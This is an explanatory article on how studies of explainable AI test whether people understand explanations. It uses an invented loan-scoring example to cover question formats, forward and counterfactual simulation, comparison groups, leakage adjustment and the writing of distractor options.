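# Testing whether people understand AI explanations: how question format and wrong answer options change the result

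## What a test of understanding asks people to do

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. A neural network stores what it has learned as millions or billions of numbers, and a doctor who read all of them would still not know why the network flagged one scan and not another. Researchers therefore add an explanation, which is anything they show a person to convey why a model gave an output or how the model works.

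Whether an explanation works depends on what people take from it, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them questions afterwards, but few researchers do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, tested the explanations on people. They searched by keywords in titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Many of the tests they found were weak. Participants said yes or no to whether a method seemed explainable, or compared it with a clearly worse alternative, which sometimes contained grammatical errors.

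### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On a chest X-ray, it might be a heatmap that marks one corner of the left lung in red. A rule gives a condition and a result, such as "if the email contains a link and the sender is unknown, mark it as spam". Example images are the training images that the model treats as most similar to the input, such as four photographs shown beside one it has labelled "finch". A language model can also supply reasoning text, such as "Clause 8 requires the landlord's written consent, the letter contains none, so the tenant may not sublet".

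Feature attributions are the dominant type of explanation in some fields. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found them in 58 of the 82 user studies it covered.

### One loan applicant, three questions

Suppose a bank has a model that scores loan applicants on six features: income, savings, existing debt, missed payments in the past two years, years in the current job, and the size of the loan. One applicant, Dana, earns £32,000, has £4,000 in savings, owes £9,000, has missed three payments, has held her job for five years and wants to borrow £10,000. The model rejects her. The explanation reads: "The two features that counted most towards this decision were missed payments and existing debt."

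This is a local explanation, which covers a single decision. A global explanation covers general patterns in the model's decisions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives nearly the same example of a local explanation, the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application.

A researcher now takes the explanation off the screen and puts one of these questions to the participant:

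- Forced choice: "Which two features counted most towards the decision on Dana? (a) Income and savings. (b) Missed payments and existing debt. (c) Existing debt and loan size. (d) Years in job and income."
- Free recall: "Write down what you remember of the explanation of Dana's decision."
- Behaviour prediction: "Sam earns £30,000, has £2,000 in savings, owes £1,000, has missed no payments, has held his job for two years and wants to borrow £10,000. Will the model approve or reject him?"

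The forced-choice question tests recognition, which means identifying the right answer among the options shown. Option (b) is right, and the other three are distractors, or wrong options. Someone who picks at random has a one in four chance of being right, so the chance level is 25%, or ten correct answers in a test of forty such questions. Participants who remember only half the explanation can score much higher, depending on which half they remember. One who remembers only "missed payments" will choose (b) every time, because no other option contains it, and has an expected score of 100%. One who remembers only "existing debt" has to guess between (b) and (c), and has an expected score of 50%.

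In free recall, participants have to produce the answer themselves, with no options to choose from. Six features make fifteen possible pairs, so even someone who remembered all six but not which two mattered would guess the right pair only about 7% of the time. The two participants who half remember the answer would each write down one feature, and the scorer would have to decide how much credit to give it. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that multiple choice may overestimate understanding, because people can recognise an answer they could not have reproduced, or simply guess it.

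The question about Sam requires participants to go beyond Dana's explanation, which doesn't mention him. The explanation lists two features but leaves out whether each helps or hurts an applicant, what score an applicant must reach, and whether the same two features dominate in Sam's case. A participant who answers "approve" has probably assumed that missed payments and debt count against people, noticed that Sam has little of either, and hoped the rest would not matter. Much of that reasoning relies on common sense about banks. The prediction question is also a forced choice, but it has two options instead of four because the model has only two outputs, so the chance level is 50%. A researcher can choose what to ask about independently of how participants must answer.

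In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output for a given input, as with Sam. In counterfactual simulation, the participant is given an input and its output, and either predicts how the output changes when someone alters the input ("What if Dana had missed no payments?") or finds an alteration that changes it ("What would get Dana approved?"). Doshi-Velez and Kim defined both tasks, and their definition of forward simulation requires the participant to predict the model's output even when that output is wrong. If the model wrongly rejects creditworthy people who have just changed jobs, the correct prediction is that it will reject them.

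*Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines the two tasks in symbols, simplified here. Here *x* is the applicant's six values, *f*(*x*) is the model's output and *e* is the explanation. In forward simulation, the participant makes a guess, *g*(*x*, *e*), based on the values and the explanation together, and succeeds when *g*(*x*, *e*) = *f*(*x*). In counterfactual simulation, the participant changes *x* into a new input *x′* and succeeds when *f*(*x′*) is the output they wanted. Participants in that study could change only one value, to keep the task simple. Some explanations amount to a simplified copy of the model, and the copy can disagree with the original, so a participant may follow the copy faithfully and still get the model wrong.

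Answers to the forced-choice and free-recall questions are scored against the explanation. If the attribution method was wrong and the model actually rejected Dana's application because of her income, a participant who answers "missed payments and existing debt" still gets full marks. Only the prediction question is scored against the model. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report a proposal by the philosopher Timo Speith to distinguish between understanding the explanation, understanding the output and understanding the model.

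### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

All three questions are proxies for the real job that people, such as bank staff, use explanations to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by how closely they resemble that job.

In application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task. The bank's own loan officers would review applications with the explanations, and the researcher would measure whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to compare the explanations with ones written by humans. This evidence is the most direct available, but also the most expensive because it takes experts' time.

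Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task, ideally without losing what is essential in it. The questions about Dana and Sam are an example. Lay participants can answer them, so samples can be larger, and the researcher can control conditions that a working bank would not let anyone change, such as how many seconds a person has to read. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores the explanation on a formal property, such as brevity. Dana's explanation would score well on brevity because it mentions only two of six features. Doshi-Velez and Kim think functionally-grounded evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model being explained is interpretable, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

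Doshi-Velez and Kim's term "binary forced choice" can be confusing. They use it for a simplified task in which a person sees a pair of explanations and picks the better one. This task records a preference, so unlike the forced-choice question about Dana, it has no right answer. The two kinds of result should be reported separately. Another of their examples shows how prediction and recognition can overlap. Topic models are programs that group words into themes, and in the usual test of them people must tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this as forward simulation, although the participant only has to spot the odd one out.

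They leave open which features of a real task a simplified one must preserve. The explanation stays on the loan officer's screen, so she hardly needs to remember it, but she does need to notice when a rejection is wrong. A recall test doesn't measure that, and a prediction test measures it at best indirectly. Results on simplified tasks have also sometimes failed to predict how people decide on real ones.

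### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers have not settled what understanding is, but researchers still need a way to study it. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing it by what a person can do, and they sort the relevant abilities into six clusters. Recognizing means grasping what a piece of information stands for, such as knowing that the number 412 on a screen is Dana's credit score. It does not mean picking an answer from a list. Assessing is judging whether an output is adequate. Predicting is anticipating what the system will do, and intervening is acting on the system to reach a goal. Explaining means giving the causes of an output or describing how the parts of the system produce it. Designing, the most demanding, means specifying the components of a system that meets given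 requirements.

Predicting and explaining draw on different knowledge, so a person may be able to do one but not the other. A clerk who has watched thousands of applications go through may predict the model's decisions from habit, with no idea how it combines the features. Speith and colleagues accept that people can learn to predict just by observing inputs and outputs. To intervene, a person works back from a desired outcome to the changes that would produce it, which typically requires knowing which variables to change. Unlike intervening, explaining requires the person to put such knowledge into words.

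In this scheme, counterfactual simulation falls into two clusters. Working out what would happen to Dana if she had no missed payments is predicting, while finding the change that would get her approved is intervening. Free recall ranks low because Speith and colleagues place remembering close to recognizing, at the bottom of their hierarchy. A participant who recites Dana's explanation perfectly has therefore shown rather little understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) makes a similar but coarser distinction between comprehension ("knowing that") and enabledness ("knowing how" to do or decide something), each of which runs from shallow to deep.

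The account faces two objections. The first is that a person might understand and still lack the ability, like an expert who is very bad at putting things into words. Speith and colleagues mostly grant this, and reply that they want a concept useful for research rather than a definition. The second, more serious objection is that a person might pass without understanding, by parroting an explanation or by guessing luckily when the system has only a few possible outputs. They answer that parroting is not really explaining and a lucky guess is not really predicting, and that a careful researcher can expose both by asking people to reformulate the explanation or to predict a range of counterfactual cases. This answer preserves the concept, but it relies entirely on whoever writes the test to rule out parroting and lucky guesses. They also concede that for anyone with a stricter notion of understanding,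 a measured ability remains a fallible proxy.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this account. They had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a graph. They treated accurate prediction as evidence of understanding, but said that no single ability fully captures it.

### How much the measures vary

In practice researchers have measured "understanding" in many ways. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and sorted what they measured into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of human and AI. They split understanding further into subjective, where people rate their own grasp, and objective, where people face a task; the two often disagree. By their listing, 25 of the 97 papers tested objective understanding.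 The common tasks look like this when applied to the bank's model:

| Task in Rong and colleagues' survey | A question about the loan model | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model approve or reject Sam? | 50% |
| Relative simulation | Which of these four applicants will get the highest score? | 25% |
| Counterfactual simulation | What would you change on Dana's form to get her approved? | None, as there are no options |
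| Feature importance query | Does the model use years in job, yes or no? | 50% |
| Marginal effects query | Does a higher income raise the score, yes or no? | 50% |
| Failure prediction | Will the model's decision on Sam be wrong, yes or no? | 50% |

A score of 60% would be modest on the question about Sam but impressive on the question about four applicants. The tasks also suit different models. Rong and colleagues repeat computer scientist Zachary Lipton's caution that simulation is a reasonable measure only if the model is simple enough for a person to hold in mind; for larger models, researchers need easier questions, such as which features the model uses at all.

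*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to find out how users think an AI system works, lists eleven methods, more than that survey does. They include thinking aloud during a task, drawing a diagram of the system, teaching the explanation back, finding errors planted in an explanation, and choosing the explanation that best fits one's beliefs. The review rates prediction as a quick way to learn about a person's thinking, but recommends collecting a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction. That advice seems sound, since an answer of "approve" for Sam does not by itself show whether the participant used the explanation or just thought he sounded reliable.

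No standard has emerged. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that attempts at a unified framework have not led to consensus, partly because researchers keep redefining the same properties. Speith's review, as Stumpf and colleagues summarise it, found nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications. Verheyden and colleagues found no shared guidelines for writing questionnaires on how people picture an AI system, so they built their own, with 16% of the points for facts, 36% for simulation and 48% for explanations in the participant's own words. These weights affect the score. Someone who got all the facts, half the simulation questions and none of the written explanations right would score 34%, compared with 50% if the three parts counted equally.

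In the same study, Verheyden and colleagues gave 70 people, half of them human resources staff and half job seekers, a dashboard showing how fairly a job-matching algorithm treated different groups. Forty-two correctly named the most disadvantaged group, but people's scores on the understanding questionnaire did not predict whether they would. The researchers think people could find the answer without knowing what the fairness measures meant, because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups fare worst. Tests of memory can also be passed without understanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares this to a student who passes an exam by memorising the answers and then cannot solve a related problem.

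Suppose the bank rewrites its explanations, and correct answers to the four-option question about Dana rise from 45% to 70%. Participants may have learned more about the model. Or the new text may happen to use the same words as option (b), so that people can find the answer by matching phrases. We can't tell from the score alone whether understanding improved or the answer became easier to find.

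## Setting a task in which people predict the model's behaviour

Asking participants to predict the model's decisions avoids part of this problem, because the right answer is the model's own output and doesn't depend on the explanation's wording. Participants usually study some of the model's decisions along with explanations of them, then predict its output for new inputs. The researcher compares their scores with those of people who studied the same decisions without explanations. For example, the bank might show people sixteen past applications and then ask about sixteen new applicants like Sam. Each step involves design choices, and some of them change the score by more than most explanations do.

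### The learning phase

Learning phases are usually short. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave participants 16 examples. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave them 15, in three batches of five with a test after each batch.

Participants can look at the examples or predict each output before they see it. Baer and colleagues had people predict 20 outputs with feedback on each, then 20 more without any. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) also had people guess the answer before seeing it in ten training cases, and they say their pilot studies confirmed that this helps people learn.

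People learn about the model from feedback even when they get no explanation. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, one of the models sorted photographs of leaves into two plant families. Participants who saw only the photographs and the model's outputs predicted those outputs correctly 70.1% of the time in the first test and 78.6% in the third. If only the explanation group had seen the model's outputs, a rise like that would have looked like a benefit of the explanation. Both groups therefore need the same examples and feedback.

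Feedback on people's predictions sometimes teaches them almost nothing about how a model behaves. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed people a passage and a question, asked them to mark the words a model would give as its answer, and then showed them the model's actual answer. They had trained one of the models to return the last word of the question wherever it appeared in the passage. Asked when a Latin form of "Norman" was first recorded, such a model answers "recorded". After 15 practice answers, which the researchers discarded, people who saw no explanations marked this model's answer on 16% of questions and the true answer on 48%.

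In that experiment people got feedback throughout the test. This gave them more chances to learn, but the average mixed their early answers with later, better-informed ones. Baer and colleagues withheld feedback during the test, which gives a cleaner measure of what people knew when it began.

### The test phase: reading or remembering the explanation

If the explanation stays on the screen during the test, the score depends on how well people can use it while they read it. Removing it before the test makes the score depend on what they learned from it and can apply to new cases. *Rules or Weights?* found a large difference between the two in an experiment with 340 people and more than 27,000 trials.

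Participants predicted how an AI would classify either mushrooms or wines, each described by six attributes. The explanations were global, so the same one applied to every case. One group got a small decision tree, a series of questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 11. Another got a table of weights to multiply by the attribute values and add up, and a third got a mixture of the two. Everyone did 40 forward-simulation trials with feedback. In some trials the explanation was on the screen, and in others participants worked from memory.

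People predicted the AI correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when they could see the tree, but only 63.9% for both when they worked from memory. People given the weights did about equally well whether they could see them or had to remember them. Interviews with 24 students before the main experiment suggest why. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall each attribute, its threshold and the branch that follows, and one student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Some students given the weights remembered only which attributes pushed the decision in each direction.

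The choice of test also changed which explanation looked better. People scored higher with the tree than with the weights on mushrooms when they could read the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%), but higher with the weights on wine when they had to remember it (72.3% against 63.9%). The researchers reported no other reliable difference between the two explanations in forward simulation. They conclude that people internalise weights more easily. The wine result fits that conclusion, but on mushrooms people scored only 65.6% with the weights in front of them, so they may have learned little from the weights that they could later forget.

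Every participant had seen the explanation in other trials, so the scores from memory are not a no-explanation baseline. The researchers turned away 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly as many as took part, so the results come from people who could already read the charts.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the same team, did include a group that never saw explanations. They recruited 335 people, trained them on ten cases, and tested them both with and without the explanation. People who had trained with explanations generally did better than those who had not, even when tested without them, so they seem to have retained something. The reliability of the difference varied by dataset.

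González and colleagues nevertheless argue against removing the explanation. They think people cannot learn a model's behaviour from the few examples an experiment has time for, unless the task is very easy, and that people who haven't learned it rely on what they already believe. Removing the explanation also makes the test differ from the training. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants did report trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues made a sensible compromise. They hid the explanations of the test images but let people look back at the training examples, so people had less to remember but were told nothing about the case they were predicting.

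### The test phase: what to ask for

Most studies have participants predict a class label, such as "approve" or "reject", and often use only two classes to keep the task manageable. A label is easy to score but gives little information about how close the person came. Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant a score out of 100 and approves anyone who reaches 60. A participant who predicts "approve" because they expect Sam to score 62 is marked wrong if the model gives him 59, while a participant who expects 95 for an applicant who gets 61 is marked right, despite being 34 points off instead of 3.

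Asking for a number keeps that information. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people read a description of an apartment and estimated the price a model would predict, and the researchers measured how far off the estimates were. Such answers have no simple chance level, so the result means little without a comparison group. González and colleagues instead asked people for words from a passage. This makes lucky guesses rare, but people often marked slightly more or less than the expected phrase, and the researchers had to judge the answers by hand.

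The other choice is between forward and counterfactual simulation, and Hase and Bansal used both. In their counterfactual test, people predicted the model's output for an edited input. The explanation could stay on the screen because it was about the original input. In one item, the original was the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classed as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and "has" with "looks". One explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words. The edit didn't change either word, so a reader could work out that the output would stay positive. Among people shown that explanation or one based on a similar review, five of six answers to this item were right, up from three of six before they saw the explanation.

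A program made the edits, and as the example shows, it did not always produce natural English. Hase and Bansal defend using such inputs, arguing that the model will still produce an output and people should be able to predict it. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand the model in general. A bank that cares only about real applicants would do better to edit the forms by hand.

In *Rules or Weights?*, participants completed the forward trials and then 40 counterfactual trials, in which they had to find an edit that flipped the AI's decision. On wine, people with the weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with the tree 26.8%; on mushrooms the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that counterfactual simulation is harder than forward simulation because people have to reason backwards. The scores are lower, but the two tasks are hard to compare. Guessing gets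 half of the forward trials right, but it isn't known how often a random edit would flip the decision. The counterfactual trials also always came second, and if the procedure was the same as in the interviews, participants got no feedback on them.

The explanation itself may have caused some of the failures on wine. The tree was a simplified copy of the AI, and it could put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place even though the researchers had chosen cases so that the two agreed 90% of the time. When the researchers simulated participants with a model of human memory and reasoning, the strategy of moving an attribute just past one of the tree's thresholds did very badly on wine. They also estimated that people with the tree repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. The score of 26.8% therefore reflects shortcuts and a poor explanation as well as poor understanding.

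### The comparison group

To interpret a prediction score, researchers need a baseline that shows how well people predict the model's behaviour without explanations. They can get one by testing the same people with and without explanations, or by testing separate groups. The two best-known experiments of this kind used different methods.

Hase and Bansal tested the same people first without explanations and then with them. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and the true labels, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations followed by a round with them. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came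 back for a second test, and Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers in total.

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The experiment compared five kinds of explanation. LIME assigns weights to a few features of the input, Anchor gives a rule, Prototype shows the most similar known example, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that flips the output. Composite combines the other four. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two result columns and the last two divide the same answers differently.

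| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant, and both are uncertain by almost nine points either way. With twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive would be unsurprising even if no explanation worked. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly.

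By the second round of the forward test, people had read the examples twice and seen every question before, so practice could also account for an improvement. Hase and Bansal therefore claim too much when they say the design means that only the explanations can. Colin and colleagues and González and colleagues also criticise the fixed order. Practice would tend to make explanations look better than they are, which casts more doubt on the two positive results than on the eighteen others. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much people gain from practice alone.

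Colin and colleagues used separate groups instead. They recruited 1,150 people online and compared six ways of producing heatmaps on three image tasks, with about 30 people per group. One group saw no heatmaps. To test whether an extra picture made people pay more attention, another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the model. That group scored between 0.94 and 1.02 times as well as the group with no heatmaps, so the extra picture didn't seem to have that effect.

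In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. Averaged over the three tests, people who saw no heatmaps predicted the model's answers correctly 61.6% of the time. People who saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the best method on this task, were correct 82.5% of the time, an improvement of 21 points. In the second task, which used leaves, the best method improved accuracy by about 10 points. In the third, where the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no method helped.

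The researchers offer a plausible reason for the failure. A heatmap shows which part of an image the model is using, but not which feature of that part matters. Highlighted snow behind a wolf is easy to interpret, but a red patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model is responding to the ear's length, shape or colour. Across the tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, this correlation is based on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

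Testing people twice takes fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. Using separate groups avoids practice effects and lets a researcher add a new explanation later without repeating the experiment. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 per method and task, so there is little reason to accept practice effects for simple tasks with lay participants. With doctors or loan officers, who are scarce and expensive, testing people twice may be the only option.

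### When the explanation gives away the output

The reasoning text about the lease ended "so the tenant may not sublet". Anyone who reads that can predict the model's answer, even without having seen the lease. This is leakage, where the explanation reveals the output and people can score well without learning why the model produced it. Colin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a heatmap that only encodes the output, which would let everyone who saw it predict the model perfectly without understanding anything about it.

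Leakage from a feature attribution is harder to spot. Many methods mark the evidence for the class the model predicted. Given a photograph of a dog beside a cat, such a method may colour in only the dog, so a viewer can tell that the model predicted "dog". *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that these methods can make the predicted class look more likely than it is and leave out features that support other classes.

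Bar charts can also reveal the answer. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, one group saw a bar for each feature, pointing towards one class or the other. When the bars were visible, everyone who did better than random seemed to add up the bars and pick the side with the larger total. People can do this without knowing how alcohol content affects the model's prediction about a wine, so a score on a test with visible bars mostly shows that they can read the chart. When the bars were removed, only 32–65% of people, depending on the dataset, still seemed to use this method, by recalling or estimating what the bars would have been. The researchers' simulated participants did as well with visible bars after one training case as after thirteen, so the training had taught them nothing they needed.

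The simplest remedy is to explain the training examples but not the test items, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test. This is less useful for reasoning text, which usually explains one answer to one question and may teach people little about how the model will answer the next. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore left the explanation visible and corrected the score for leakage. They used a language model in place of a human participant.

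Their method needs three predictions for each item: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both together. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, the item counts as leaking. The researcher then works out how much the explanation adds to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking items, and averages the two results. In symbols, LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁), where LAS₀ is the average change for non-leaking items and LAS₁ the average change for leaking ones. Here is an invented example with 100 loan applications:

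| | Items | Right from the application alone | Right from application and explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) | −10 points |

Without the adjustment, accuracy rises from 70% to 92%, an uplift of 22 points. The adjusted score is the average of +30 and −10, which is 10 points. Explanations that don't reveal the answer mislead people slightly, and the unadjusted uplift doesn't show this.

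Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by humans leaked the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They do not consider this a fault, since a good explanation often states its conclusion, but it makes raw accuracy a poor guide. On the common-sense questions, the stand-in predicted the output 90.1% of the time with the human explanations and 92.3% with explanations from a model trained to justify its own answers. Adjusting for leakage reversed the ranking, with scores of +14.7 for the human explanations and −1.3 for the model's.

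The adjustment has three weaknesses. It gives both groups the same weight, so in the loan example 20 applications count for as much as the other 80. It also works poorly when there are only two outputs, because someone who learns nothing from an explanation still guesses right half the time, which puts about half of the uninformative explanations in the leaking group. Finally, the result depends on who makes the predictions. When three of the researchers took the stand-in's place for 600 items, they could guess the output from 87 of the 214 explanations it had classed as non-leaking. Hiding the explanation during the test is cleaner where the task allows it.

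### When people solve the task themselves

A good model and a competent person will usually agree even if the person knows nothing about the model. Suppose there are two classes, and the model and the person are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With only two classes, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so a person who uses their own answer as the prediction is correct 82% of the time. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the general formula, *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. A score of 82% looks like good understanding when chance is 50%, but this person reached it just by classifying the items themselves.

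In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) asked people which of two labels an AI had given to a photograph. One of the two was always the true label. Without explanations, people chose the true label 73% of the time, although the AI had mislabelled 59 of the 89 photographs. The researchers propose that people start by assuming the AI will label a photograph as they would.

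Balancing the test items removes the advantage. Suppose the model was right on 16 of 32 items and wrong on the other 16. The person who is right 90% of the time matches the model on an average of 14.4 of the first 16 items, but only 1.6 of the rest, because matching the model there means being wrong. The total is 16 out of 32, or 50%, and someone who is right 60% or 100% of the time would get the same score. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of all four combinations of answer and correctness, which at the bank would be correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct rejections and wrong rejections. Always answering "approve" then also scores 50%.

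This works only if people's errors are independent of the model's. If both tend to get the same difficult items wrong, some of the advantage remains. Suppose a person is right on 95% of the items the model gets right but on only 60% of those it gets wrong. On a balanced test, this person matches the model on 95% of one half and 40% of the other, which averages 67.5%, without knowing anything about the model. A comparison group is still necessary, because it will have the same advantage.

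Balancing also requires many model errors. A researcher needs about 160 items to find 16 mistakes by a model that is right 90% of the time. Colin and colleagues chose kit foxes and red foxes because their model often confused the two. But it probably confused them because they look alike, which is also how the researchers explain why the heatmaps failed. Using these foxes made a fair test possible, but it may also have made the test unusually hard.

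Another approach is to stop people from solving the task themselves. *Rules or Weights?* did not tell its interview participants that the AI was sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and labelled the outputs Type 1 and Type 2. Other studies have used invented domains, such as recommending medicines to aliens. Hiding or inventing the domain is easier than collecting errors, but it removes the background knowledge that a real loan officer, for example, would use to make sense of an explanation.

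González and colleagues instead included a model whose answers people couldn't predict from common sense, the one that repeats the last word of the question. They compared two methods of highlighting the words that mattered to a model. With a good model, people predicted the answer 84% of the time using a method called integrated gradients and 79% using a simpler one. With the repeating model, they did better using the simpler method, at 69% against 58%. Testing only the good model would have led researchers to choose the wrong method for the cases where people most need help. All of these scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the highlights stayed visible during the test and may have pointed to the answer.

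Whether an explanation seems to help can depend on the mix of items the AI got right and wrong. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, heatmaps made people about 14 points better at predicting the AI on photographs it got wrong and about 3 points worse on those it got right. The AI got two-thirds of the 89 photographs wrong, so the average gain was about 8 points. With equal numbers of each, it would have been between 5 and 6. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the photographs had been picked at random, the average would have been a loss of about one point. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results for the two kinds of item separately, though each figure is then based on fewer answers.

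## Writing the wrong options in a forced-choice question

The options in a prediction test are the model's possible outputs, so the researcher can make the test harder only by choosing different cases. When the question is about the explanation, the researcher has to write the wrong options, and different wrong options can change the score a lot even when people know the same things.

### An easy and a hard set of options

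The explanation for Dana named missed payments and existing debt. Suppose it is no longer on the screen, and the question is which two features counted most towards her rejection. Here are two possible sets of options:

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Income and savings | Missed payments and income |
| (b) | **Missed payments and existing debt** | **Missed payments and existing debt** |
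| (c) | Years in job and loan size | Existing debt and loan size |
| (d) | Savings and loan size | Income and loan size |

Someone who remembers only one of the two features can still pick (b) in the easy set, but has to guess between (b) and one other option in the hard set.

Suppose 40 out of 100 participants remember both features, 40 remember only one, and 20 remember neither and guess. On the easy set, about 85 will answer correctly: the 80 who remember at least one feature and 5 of the guessers. On the hard set, about 65 will answer correctly: the 40 who remember both, 20 of the 40 who remember only one, and 5 of the guessers.

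The options also determine which improvements the test can detect. If the bank rewrites the explanation and the 40 people who remembered one feature now remember both, the score on the hard set rises from 65% to 85%, while the score on the easy set stays at 85%. If instead the 20 people who remembered nothing now remember one feature, the score rises by 15 points on the easy set and 5 points on the hard set.

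Carelessly written hard distractors can reveal the answer. For example, a researcher might keep one correct feature in each distractor and change the other, writing "missed payments and income", "missed payments and savings" and "existing debt and loan size". Missed payments then appear in three of the four options and existing debt in two, while every other feature appears once. A participant who has never seen the explanation can find the answer by picking the two most common features. In the hard set above, each of the four features appears twice, so counting them doesn't help.

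Distractors can also test something other than memory for the features. Suppose the question is what the explanation established, and the options are:

- Missed payments and existing debt counted most in the decision on Dana.
- Missed payments and existing debt count most in the bank's decisions generally.
- The bank would have approved Dana if she had missed no payments.
- Paying off her debt would get Dana approved.

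All four options mention a correct feature, so remembering the features is not enough. To choose the first option, a participant must know that the explanation covers a single decision and doesn't describe what would change it.

Thomas Haladyna, Steven Downing and Michael Rodriguez reviewed the advice to writers of school and university exams in 2002, and recommended making every distractor plausible and basing distractors on mistakes that students typically make. Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of studies concluded that three options are usually enough, since writers seldom find more than two wrong answers that attract anyone. If nobody picks option (d), a four-option question works like a three-option one, and any correction for guessing has to allow for that. A 2017 review by Mark Gierl and colleagues describes writing distractors either from a common misconception or by changing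 part of the right answer. The hard set for Dana uses the second method. To use the first, a researcher could ask a few pilot participants to describe the explanation in their own words, and turn their mistakes into options.

An exam writer, however, usually wants to separate strong students from weak ones, while a researcher testing explanations wants to know whether people learned enough from an explanation to use it. The hard set is the right test if the bank's staff have to tell customers exactly which two features counted, but the easy set may be good enough if they only need to know that the rejection had something to do with repayment.

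In prediction tests with many classes, the other classes act as distractors. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested *I-CEE*, a method for choosing example images to suit each user, on sets of four similar classes, such as four species of auklet, a seabird. Their simulated user could not tell crested from least auklets, or parakeet from rhinoceros auklets, and gave each pair a single label. If the four species were equally common and the model labelled them all correctly, this user would predict the model's label correctly half the time. The same user would be right every time if the options were a crested auklet, a lorry, a teapot and a violin.

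### Choosing between two images

The clearest evidence that similar options lower scores comes from research on units, the small components of an image-recognition network. A unit's activation is how strongly it responds to a given image. Researchers often explain a unit by showing people images that activate it strongly. These can be natural photographs or synthetic images that a program has adjusted to make the activation as high as possible.

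*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested such explanations by showing people a set of reference images for a unit and then two new photographs. People had to pick the photograph that activated the unit strongly. In the main experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% of the time with synthetic ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance (50%).

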